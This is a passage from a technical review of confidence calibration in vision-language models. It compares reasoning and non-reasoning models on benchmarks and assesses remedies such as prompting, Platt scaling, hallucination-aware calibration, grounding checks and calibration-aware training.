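In most reasoning models, the chain of thought is only text. The model can attend to the visual tokens again, but these were computed once, at the start, so rereading them cannot recover detail that the encoder lost. Some models can also crop or enlarge a region of the image while they reason, and the encoder turns the result into new visual tokens.

Cropping and enlarging part of an image can recover fine detail. In Gemma 3, each visual token covers 56 × 56 pixels of an 896 × 896 image. If a model with the same encoder crops a 224 × 224 region and enlarges it to 896 × 896, each token covers only 14 × 14 of the original pixels, so a hairline fracture that filled a corner of one token could extend across several. Cropping won't help if the model chooses the wrong region or can't interpret the detail even when it is clear.

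Xuan and colleagues place o3 and the smaller o4-mini in this group, and o1, an earlier OpenAI model, among those that reason mainly in text. GPT-4.1 has no special training for extended reasoning, but every model was prompted to reason step by step, so this isn't a comparison between reasoning and no reasoning. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence. Accuracy plus ECE is the upper limit on mean confidence.

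| Model | MMMU-Pro | Highest possible mean confidence | MathVision | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% / 0.047 | 78% | 56.0% / 0.111 | 67% |
| o4-mini | 68.7% / 0.174 | 86% | 52.4% / 0.327 | 85% |
| o1 | 70.4% / 0.245 | 95% | 51.0% / 0.447 | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% / 0.321 | 97% | 43.0% / 0.535 | 97% |

The result for o3 is the strongest evidence that a reasoning model can be well calibrated on difficult images. Its mean confidence fell from at least 69% on MMMU-Pro to at most 67% on the harder MathVision. o1's confidence probably didn't fall. On MMMU-Pro, o1's accuracy was 5.4 points higher than GPT-4.1's and its ECE was 7.6 points lower, so most of o1's calibration advantage came from higher accuracy.

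Reasoning in text alone does less well on IsoBench, which presents the same problems as pictures and as text. The table gives ECE for models including two versions of Kimi-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Model | Pictures | Text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| o1 | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| Kimi-VL, plain version | 0.411 | 0.372 |
| Kimi-VL, thinking version | 0.462 | 0.284 |
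| o4-mini | 0.110 | 0.058 |
| o3 | 0.037 | 0.081 |

Compared with GPT-4.1, o1 was slightly better calibrated on text but worse on pictures. The thinking version of Kimi-VL differed from the plain one in the same way. This would be expected if reasoning in text improved the model's deductions without making it more doubtful about what it saw. However, ECE alone can't show whether the worse calibration on pictures came from higher confidence or lower accuracy. On MMMU-Pro, which also has pictures, both text-reasoning models were better calibrated than their counterparts.

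Xuan and colleagues conclude that reasoning with images improves calibration, but two of their own results make it doubtful that this explains why o3 is well calibrated. First, o4-mini also reasons with images and was almost as accurate as o3 on MathVision, but its ECE was three times as high. Second, o3 was also well calibrated on chess and puzzle problems given as text, with an ECE of 0.106, compared with 0.425 for o1 and 0.460 for GPT-4.1. Some other part of o3's training may have taught it to state lower confidence on hard problems.

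OpenAI has not published enough about o3 to identify that part. Its training differs from GPT-4.1's in many ways besides reasoning, and Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain o3's lead. They also tested only two models of this type, both from one company. *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that open models such as GLM-4.5V and DeepEyes-7B have since gained tools for enlarging or resizing images. Comparing the confidence of one of these models with the tools on and off would be a much cleaner test.

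### The same model with and without reasoning

*The Cost of Reasoning* comes closest to isolating the effect of reasoning on confidence. It tested Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B and two sizes of Qwen3-VL with and without a prompt to reason step by step. The questions came from four collections: general knowledge about photographs, visual mathematics, academic questions printed inside images, and cat and dog breeds. The breed questions served as a control because reasoning hardly helps to recognise breeds.

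The main score was the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how quickly the error rate falls as one discards the least confident answers. It is 1 if all the wrong answers are discarded first and 0 if the order is random. Like AUROC, it measures how well confidence ranks the answers, not the size of the overconfidence gap.

Without reasoning, token-level confidence was good at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. With reasoning, it became substantially worse at this, even on datasets where accuracy improved. The decline was larger still when the researchers compared the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B with a version that Alibaba had trained to reason. Agreement between ten sampled answers remained a good guide to correctness and often became a better one.

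This happens because the reasoning usually contains the answer before the model formally gives it. In one example, a model measured a 2-inch length as 3 inches both with and without reasoning, but with reasoning, the probability of "3" rose sharply as the text approached that conclusion. By the end, the probability showed mainly that the answer matched the preceding text.

Basic probability shows why agreement doesn't suffer in the same way. If r is a chain of reasoning and a is an answer, then

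p(a | image, question) = Σ p(r | image, question) · p(a | image, question, r)

where the sum runs over all the chains the model might write. Token-level confidence after reasoning is only the last factor, for the one chain that the model did write. Suppose six of ten chains conclude "3 inches" and four conclude "2 inches", and each chain ends with its answer at 99% probability. Token-level confidence is 99% every time, but agreement is 60%, which reveals the uncertainty. Neither measure reveals a misreading that recurs in all ten chains.

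The results for a third measure, in which the model judged whether its own answer was correct, were mixed.

Longer reasoning chains had lower token-level confidence on average, so length alone didn't explain the loss of ranking quality. This correlation doesn't show that length lowers confidence, because models tend to write more about harder questions, on which they should be less confident anyway.

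*CALIBER* (2026), a study of text-only models, distinguishes a model's confidence before reasoning from its confidence afterwards. Before reasoning, the model can estimate how likely it is to solve a problem of this kind. Afterwards, it should estimate how likely its particular solution is to be right. Comparing the two estimates for the same image would show whether reasoning raised the model's confidence, and whether it did so more for right answers than for wrong ones.

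*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), also about text-only models, proposes that longer reasoning makes a model's text more consistent with itself, which leads the model to state higher confidence. But Xuan and colleagues cite earlier work in which training text models to reason improved their stated confidence. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* suggests that both effects are limited for pictures, because a model's stated confidence depended little on what it had written.

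### Does reasoning make models more willing to decline?

A model that recognises it can't see something should decline to answer. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) tested this in *TRAPSBench* with pairs of simulated physics videos. One video in each pair showed the outcome. In the other, a wall hid it, or the video stopped before a chaotic process such as a dice roll had finished. They also asked unanswerable questions about complete videos, such as one about a ball of a colour that wasn't there.

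The table shows how often models declined unanswerable questions, first with an ordinary prompt and then with an instruction to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that invites "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 34% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 49% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL, Instruct version | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen3-VL, Thinking version | 29% | 74% |
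| GPT-5, non-reasoning | 12% | 66% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 9% | 57% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 10% | 57% |

Reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash decline more often with either prompt and GPT-5 slightly less often. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL declined less often than the Instruct version with the ordinary prompt but more often when the prompt invited it to decline. Changing the prompt had a larger effect than reasoning did in every case.

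When the models gave answers they couldn't have known, they usually included details that weren't in the video. This happened in 87% to 99% of such answers, based on samples of about 100 per model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger reasoning budget lowered the share from 96% to 87%, but the model declined to answer about as often.

In 24% of the sampled answers from Qwen3-VL's thinking version, the reasoning expressed doubt that the final answer left out. The internal vectors of the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B also contained some evidence that a question was unanswerable. A simple classifier trained on these vectors for one type of video could separate answerable from unanswerable cases in another type, with an AUROC of up to 0.91. This figure is the best result across many layers, so it is somewhat optimistic. Still, these findings suggest that the models' answers often leave out uncertainty present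 in their reasoning or internal vectors, and that longer reasoning doesn't reliably correct this.

Pramono and colleagues counted refusals, not stated probabilities, so these results don't measure calibration.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between tasks. Xuan and colleagues' results for Kimi-VL illustrate this because they compare a plain and a thinking version of the same small model. VideoMMMU has questions about educational videos, some about what is visible and others about understanding it. Visual SimpleQA has questions about facts related to a picture.

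| Test | Plain version, accuracy / ECE | Thinking version, accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| VideoMMMU, perception | 72.3% / 0.203 | 62.0% / 0.343 |
| VideoMMMU, comprehension | 41.7% / 0.488 | 55.1% / 0.371 |
| MMMU-Pro | 38.7% / 0.492 | 45.2% / 0.433 |
| MathVision | 28.3% / 0.612 | 30.5% / 0.598 |
| Visual SimpleQA | 35.3% / 0.421 | 39.3% / 0.476 |

The thinking version was ten points less accurate on the perception questions, with a much higher ECE, but 13 points more accurate on the comprehension questions about the same kind of video, with a lower ECE. The first result agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that reasoning can harm perception, and the second agrees with the better calibration of some reasoning models on academic questions.

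Accuracy plus ECE was less than four points higher for the thinking version than for the plain one on each of the first four tests. The thinking version was therefore probably about as confident as the plain one, and its ECE was lower on three of these tests because it got more answers right, not because it had become better at recognising its mistakes.

Visual SimpleQA is an exception, because the thinking version was more accurate but had a higher ECE (0.476, up from 0.421). Xuan and colleagues calculated ECE there only for questions the model attempted, so the increase may be partly due to the thinking version attempting a different set of questions.

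Training matters too. Liu and colleagues tested only models built on Qwen2.5-VL and trained mostly with rewards for right answers, while o3 is a much larger commercial model whose training is largely secret. A reward for right answers does not directly train a model to state its confidence accurately. In *CARE*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that medical models trained to reason with reinforcement learning are miscalibrated, and that adding confidence to the reward gave the lowest ECE among the models they compared.

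The studies also measure different things. A hallucination rate measures how often a model makes false claims about an image, whereas calibration compares its confidence with its accuracy. A model that is wrong on 20% of images and always states 95% confidence is 15 points overconfident. One that is wrong on 30% and always states 70% confidence is better calibrated, even though it makes more errors. Reasoning could therefore make a model less accurate but better calibrated, or the reverse.

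The evidence is thinner for unfamiliar images. *TRAPSBench* includes no medical scans or satellite images. *The Cost of Reasoning* includes some medical scans among its academic questions, but reports results only for each collection as a whole. Reasoning effort barely changed GPT-5's accuracy on the radiology cases in RadLE. On street-level panoramas, Qian and colleagues found that high effort lowered GPT-5's accuracy at naming the country by up to 2.5%, which could be chance. Neither test recorded confidence. Byun and colleagues did record it in their tests on radiology images, and found that prompting models to reason step by step did not resolve their overconfidence.

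## What makes the confidence more trustworthy?

Recalibration on labelled examples takes little effort and brings an assistant's average confidence close to its accuracy, but it doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Telling them apart requires new information, such as repeated answers or a check against the image, or further training of the model. Changing the prompt takes even less effort, but the effect varies too much between models to rely on. Researchers mostly fitted and tested corrections on the same kind of image, so it is uncertain whether these remedies work on new kinds.

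### Changing the prompt

Byun and colleagues tried six ways of asking models to state their confidence in their answers to radiology questions. The table shows the results averaged over the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| What the prompt asks for | ECE, yes/no questions | ECE, open-ended | AUROC, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer and a percentage | 0.243 | 0.419 | 0.642 |
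| Step-by-step reasoning first | 0.270 | 0.406 | 0.654 |
| The same as the first row, with a warning of punishment for confident mistakes | 0.242 | 0.436 | 0.615 |
| Three guesses, each with a probability | 0.289 | 0.356 | 0.632 |
| A phrase such as "highly likely", which counts as 90% | 0.386 | 0.413 | 0.627 |
| An answer, then a confidence in a second message | 0.255 | 0.796 | 0.573 |

Asking for three guesses lowered ECE the most on open-ended questions, but nearly all of that improvement came from one model. InternVL3-8B's ECE fell from 0.353 to 0.140, and its AUROC rose from 0.614 to 0.742. Qwen3-VL-8B's ECE rose from 0.363 to 0.420 with the same prompt.

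The very high ECE for the two-message prompt probably comes from grading. InternVL3-8B's ECE was 0.906 on open-ended questions, which means it got at most about 9% of them right if it was overconfident throughout. It got 54% right with the prompt used for repeated sampling. The first of the two messages didn't specify a format for the answer, so the model may have written long replies that the grader rejected. This result is therefore weak evidence about whether asking for confidence separately helps.

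Step-by-step reasoning helped one family of models, Qwen3-VL, when Byun and colleagues measured confidence by agreement between repeated answers. On open-ended questions, it lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's ECE from 0.351 to 0.223 and raised its AUROC from 0.641 to 0.771. The two smaller Qwen3-VL models also improved on both measures, while both LLaVA-NeXT models got worse on both. Byun and colleagues are right that no prompting strategy helped consistently, but a hospital that uses only Qwen3-VL might still benefit from step-by-step reasoning.

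The benefit requires many more tokens. An open-ended answer took about 7 tokens without reasoning and 145 with it, so ten sampled answers took about 70 tokens without reasoning and 1,450 with it. Answers without reasoning are so short that sampling twenty of them took about as many tokens as one answer with reasoning and a stated confidence.

### Challenging the answer

*Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* tests a longer procedure that also needs no labelled examples. The researchers asked the model a medical question and warned it that it would be punished for a confident mistake. After it gave an answer and a confidence, they said they didn't think the answer was right. They then gave the whole exchange to a second language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which assigned a new confidence. The second model receives only text, so it can detect that the first model has backed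 down but can't check the scan.

The evaluation covered four open models and 1,179 closed questions from three medical collections. The table compares the procedure with asking the model for its confidence, with results averaged over the collections.

| Model | ECE, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 0.443 → 0.262 | 0.495 → 0.551 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.327 → 0.181 | 0.564 → 0.570 |
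| Molmo | 0.277 → 0.198 | 0.519 → 0.553 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.256 → 0.145 | 0.496 → 0.593 |

ECE fell by about 40% on average, but AUROC stayed below 0.6 for every model. LLaVA-NeXT's AUROC barely changed, so its ECE fell almost entirely because its confidence scores were lower, not because they separated correct answers from incorrect ones any better. A second model that lowered every confidence score by the same amount could have reduced ECE by a similar amount.

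The warning of punishment added little. Without it, average ECE was 0.271 for LLaVA-Med, 0.179 for LLaVA-NeXT and 0.214 for Molmo. The researchers didn't test the second model without further questioning, so it is unclear how much the challenge contributed.

In the published example, a model answered that a chest CT showed a liver. When challenged, it apologised and described the image as a chest CT. The second model then lowered the confidence to 7 out of 10, which the paper presents as well calibrated. But 7 out of 10 is still high for an answer the first model had just withdrawn.

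### Recalibration with labelled examples

Platt scaling is the correction that Dai and colleagues used on satellite images. It passes a confidence c through the same S-shaped curve σ to estimate the probability P that the answer is right:

P = σ(a · c + d)

To find a and d, one needs a set of answers already marked right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0). The software chooses the values that minimise

−Σ [ y · log P + (1 − y) · log(1 − P) ]

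This sum is large if P is high for wrong answers or low for right ones. Once the software has found the two numbers, correcting a new answer takes almost no computation.

Byun and colleagues split their questions into five parts and tested each correction on questions they hadn't used to fit it. With an S-shaped curve, average ECE for stated confidence fell from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended questions and was 0.038 on yes/no questions. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising staircase instead, did slightly better, with 0.035 and 0.029. All four corrected values are far below what any of the prompts achieved.

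The correction doesn't help to find wrong answers, though. Suppose a is 4 and d is −3. A wrong answer with 95% confidence then drops to 69%, and a right answer with 80% drops to 55%. Both figures may be better estimates, but the wrong answer still ranks above the right one. This holds for any two answers if a is positive:

c₁ > c₂ implies σ(a · c₁ + d) > σ(a · c₂ + d)

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so a method that preserves this order leaves AUROC unchanged. Isotonic regression can create ties but can't reverse the order of two scores, so it barely changes AUROC.

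In an extreme example, Qwen3-VL-32B's confidence was practically always 100% on the yes/no questions from SLAKE. Platt scaling replaced 100% with about 80% on every answer, which lowered its ECE from 0.197 to 0.000 but left its AUROC at 0.500.

The adaptive calibration error (ACE) in the same test fell only to 0.111, but chance could account for all of the remaining error. Each of the five parts contained about 71 answers. If the test used ten bins, each bin held about seven answers, and the accuracy of seven answers differs from a true rate of 80% by about 12 points on average. The average ACE of about 0.10 left after recalibration in the main results may therefore also be largely noise.

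Separate curves for different kinds of question can reorder answers, which a single curve can't do. For instance, a confidence of 95% might become 80% on yes/no questions and 50% on open-ended ones. AUROC over both kinds together could then rise, although the order within each kind would stay the same. Software that recognised scans could likewise apply a separate curve to answers about them, provided someone had labelled enough of those answers.

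### Adding a hallucination score

To change the order of answers within one kind of question, a correction needs information beyond the original confidence. Byun and colleagues add a score h for how likely the answer is to be a hallucination, meaning that it isn't based on what the image shows:

P = σ(a · c + b · h + d)

They call this hallucination-aware calibration. The fitted value of b was zero or negative in all 160 fits, so a higher hallucination score never raised the confidence.

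The score comes from VASE, a method that Liao and others developed for medical questions. VASE samples ten answers about the original scan and ten about a slightly altered copy that should still support the same diagnosis. It groups the answers by meaning, contrasts the two sets, and computes an entropy from the result. A higher entropy means the answer is more likely to be a hallucination. Byun and colleagues used another group's version because the original code isn't public.

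Their average values for Qwen3-VL-8B on open-ended questions show how the score can reverse a pair. When they measured confidence by agreement, a was 3.34, b was −0.94 and d was −2.37. If all 20 of the model's answers agree but h is 1, then

P = σ(3.34 − 0.94 − 2.37) = 0.51

If only 80% of its answers agree but h is 0, then P is 0.57. The more hesitant answer now ranks higher.

On average across eight models, the method raised AUROC by 5.3 points overall and by 7.3 points on open-ended questions. The largest rise was 10.1 points, for stated confidence on open-ended questions. Calibration error was about as low as with Platt scaling alone.

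Some of that advantage over stated confidence probably comes from repeated sampling rather than from the altered scans. The table shows AUROC averaged over the eight models on open-ended questions.

| Confidence score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.629 |
| Stated confidence with the hallucination score | 0.730 |
| Agreement between 20 answers | 0.702 |
| Agreement with the hallucination score | 0.745 |

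Replacing stated confidence with simple agreement gains seven points and requires as many extra answers as VASE. Still, the altered scans seem to help, because AUROC was lower when Byun and colleagues used an entropy score based only on the original image.

The advantage over other sampling-based scores also varied by model. On open-ended questions, the best result exceeded the strongest of six other scores by 10.2 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, 1.9 for InternVL3-8B and 0.2 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

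VASE predicted errors poorly on yes/no questions, where its correlation with correctness was no stronger than −0.20, compared with almost −0.5 on open-ended questions. Byun and colleagues therefore replaced it with the difference between the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", which raised AUROC from 0.639 to 0.789 for Qwen3-VL-8B. This measure needs no repeated answers beyond those used to measure agreement, but it requires access to the model's probabilities and doesn't test whether the answer depends on the scan.

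### Asking another model to find the answer in the image

Padhi and colleagues use a separate model to check whether the image supports an answer, which is called grounding. For the brain MRI on which LLaVA-Med kept giving an answer about lungs, a tool that outlines organs gave zero confidence that the image showed a lung. The same tool found the lungs on a chest X-ray with full confidence.

They combine the original confidence c, based on repeated answers, with the checking model's confidence g:

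confidence = c · g^(1/T) + C

T controls how strongly a low g reduces the result. The constant C compensates for the reduction caused by multiplying two numbers below 1. The researchers chose T and C using labelled examples.

The table gives ECE for LLaVA-1.5-7B on photographs and LLaVA-Med on scans. Each cell shows the original score, the score after simple rescaling (c^(1/T)), and the score with the best checking model, in that order.

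| How the answers became a score | Photographs | Scans |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap in wording | 0.169 / 0.081 / 0.045 | 0.031 / 0.031 / 0.004 |
| Number of different meanings | 0.410 / 0.246 / 0.125 | 0.426 / 0.201 / 0.007 |
| Entropy of the answers' probabilities | 0.445 / 0.190 / 0.096 | 0.390 / 0.215 / 0.007 |
| Entropy over groups with the same meaning | 0.108 / 0.108 / 0.029 | 0.376 / 0.222 / 0.008 |

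The results on scans look almost perfect, but they may come from a nearly constant confidence. The best values were T = 0.1 and C = 0.2, so the formula raises g to the tenth power. If g is 0.5, the result is about 0.001, and the final confidence is about 20% whatever the original score was. LLaVA-Med got most of these questions wrong. If it was right about 20% of the time, giving every answer 20% confidence would produce an ECE close to zero without separating right answers from wrong ones. An AUROC would measure that separation, but Padhi and colleagues don't report one.

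For most of the combinations on photographs, C was 0.5, so the confidence could never fall below 50%. It could exceed 100% when c and g were both high, so the formula doesn't always give a valid probability.

The comparison with simple rescaling also favors the new method, because rescaling has one adjustable number and grounding has two. Adding a constant to the rescaled score would have made the comparison fairer.

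The choice of checking model matters too. BiomedCLIP, which measures how well a medical image and a text match, gave the best results on scans. A medical version of Qwen2-VL had a higher calibration error (ECE) than simple rescaling for three of the four scores. A second model can reduce false confidence only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

### Training the model to report its doubts

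Instead of correcting the confidence afterwards, developers can reward a model for stating it accurately. *VL-Calibration* does this with reinforcement learning. The model's rating of its image description, v, and its separate rating of its reasoning combine into an overall confidence c. Leaving out the weights on each part, the reward is

R = y − (c − y)² − (v − s)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is an automatic estimate of how certain the model's reading of the image is. The middle term rewards honest probabilities in the same way as the Brier loss for EarthJev.

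The training data has no labels for whether a description is correct, so the researchers use an estimate, s. To compute it, they hide 80% of the image patches and measure how much the model's word probabilities change. They also measure how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible words. The estimate is high if the description depends on the image and the model concentrates its probability on a few words.

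This tests whether the model uses the image, but a model can use an image and still misread it. If it mistakes a shadow for a tumour, hiding the shadow will also change its description. The researchers scale s within each batch of training examples, which keeps its average near 0.5. The visual rating v is therefore better read as a comparison between images than as the probability that a description is right.

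They trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL on 12,000 questions from ViRL-39K, a varied collection of visual reasoning problems. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, AUROC and ECE, averaged over 13 tests.

| | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 51.6% / 0.524 / 0.421 | 61.0% / 0.553 / 0.401 |
| Strongest alternative method | 70.4% / 0.694 / 0.167 | 73.1% / 0.670 / 0.171 |
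| VL-Calibration | 72.7% / 0.763 / 0.098 | 76.1% / 0.764 / 0.071 |

ECE fell partly because the answers improved. The 4B model's accuracy rose by 21 points, which would have removed about half of its original calibration error even if its confidence hadn't changed. But higher accuracy alone doesn't explain the rise in AUROC from 0.524 to 0.763. Compared with the strongest alternative, AUROC was about 7 points higher for the smaller model and 9 for the larger one.

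The higher AUROC means that wrong answers are easier to identify. But *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* suggests that the models may have learned how often they succeed on each type of problem, rather than how to check their reading of the image, as the design intends.

### Medical training and calibration

*Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* is also the paper Byun and colleagues cite for the claim that radiology training raises accuracy but often worsens calibration. It gives only weak support for this claim, because its tables don't include accuracy and it compares different finished models instead of testing one model before and after medical training.

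LLaVA-Med had a higher ECE than LLaVA-NeXT. Both use the language model Mistral-7B, but they differ in more than medical training. MedVLM-R1, also a medical model, had the lowest ECE of the four before any correction. In the brain MRI audit, MedGemma-4B was slightly better calibrated than its base model.

The choice of training reward may matter more than whether the images are medical, since adding confidence to the reward gave the lowest ECE in *CARE*.

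### Does a correction carry over to other kinds of image?

Recalibrating a model on photographs can fail to correct its confidence on scans, even if it reports the same confidence on both. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to every answer and is right on 85% of photographs and 50% of scans. Recalibration on the photographs would lower its confidence to 85%, which is still 35 points too high on the scans.

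The table shows what researchers used to fit and test each remedy.

| Remedy | Fitted or trained on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling and hallucination-aware calibration (Byun and colleagues) | Radiology questions | Other radiology questions |
| Grounding (Padhi and colleagues) | Photographs and scans, separately | The same kind of image in each case |
| Separate visual and reasoning confidence (*VL-Calibration*) | Visual reasoning problems | Mostly mathematics and logic, with some general questions |
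| Platt scaling (Dai and colleagues) | Overhead images | Other overhead images |

None of these tests applied a correction fitted on photographs to scans or satellite images. The closest evidence comes from the simple rescaling in Padhi and colleagues' study, which they fitted separately on photographs and scans. Their values of T show what each correction would do to an original score of 50%:

| How the answers became a score | Fitted on photographs | Fitted on scans |
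|---|---|---|
| Overlap in wording | 67% | 46% |
| Number of different meanings | 87% | 0.1% |
| Entropy of the answers' probabilities | 93% | 0.1% |
| Entropy over groups with the same meaning | 46% | 0.1% |

For three of the four scores, the two corrections go in opposite directions. Using the photograph correction on scans would raise scores that should be lowered. The two sets of answers came from different models, so image type may not be the only cause of the difference. But the results show that a correction for one assistant and one kind of image can be badly wrong for another combination.

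Byun and colleagues tested whether hallucination-aware calibration transfers between their three radiology collections by fitting it on one and applying it to the others. They report that which collection they fitted it on made relatively little difference. Sometimes a correction fitted on another collection even worked better than one fitted on the same collection, which they attribute to overfitting.

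Confidence alone would probably not transfer so well. On open-ended questions, Qwen3-VL-8B's answers agreed with each other 95% of the time on SLAKE and 90% on VQA-Med-2019, but its accuracy was 62% on SLAKE and 41% on VQA-Med-2019. A correction that made average confidence match accuracy on SLAKE would leave confidence more than 15 points too high on VQA-Med-2019, unless the hallucination score made up the difference. All three collections contain radiology images, so the test doesn't show what would happen with pathology slides or skin photographs.

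Results for the models trained with VL-Calibration also suggest that calibration can weaken away from the training material. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

| Test | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL-39K, the source of the training questions | 81.6% / 0.026 | 83.5% / 0.033 |
| MathVision | 48.3% / 0.170 | 54.0% / 0.094 |
| MMMU-Pro | 45.8% / 0.335 | 52.2% / 0.220 |

MathVision and MMMU-Pro were almost equally hard for these models, but expected calibration error (ECE) was about twice as high on MMMU-Pro, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference. MMMU-Pro is probably less like the training questions, though the tests differ in other ways too. The training still helped on MMMU-Pro, where the 8B model's ECE was 0.518 before training.

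Training a model to assign sensible probabilities in general may improve its confidence on unfamiliar images more than adjusting that confidence with a curve fitted to one set of answers. For example, Abouelhadid and colleagues' d3-flash was usually better calibrated than the original model on overhead images, without specialised training on them.

A hospital or mapping agency can avoid relying on transfer by labelling some answers about its own images. In Byun and colleagues' tests, hallucination-aware calibration improved AUROC in many cases with 10 to 50 labelled examples, and its results stabilised at around 100 to 200. Even without fitting a calibration model, an organisation can use 200 labelled answers to measure accuracy to within about seven percentage points, which is enough to detect overconfidence gaps as large as those in the radiology tests.
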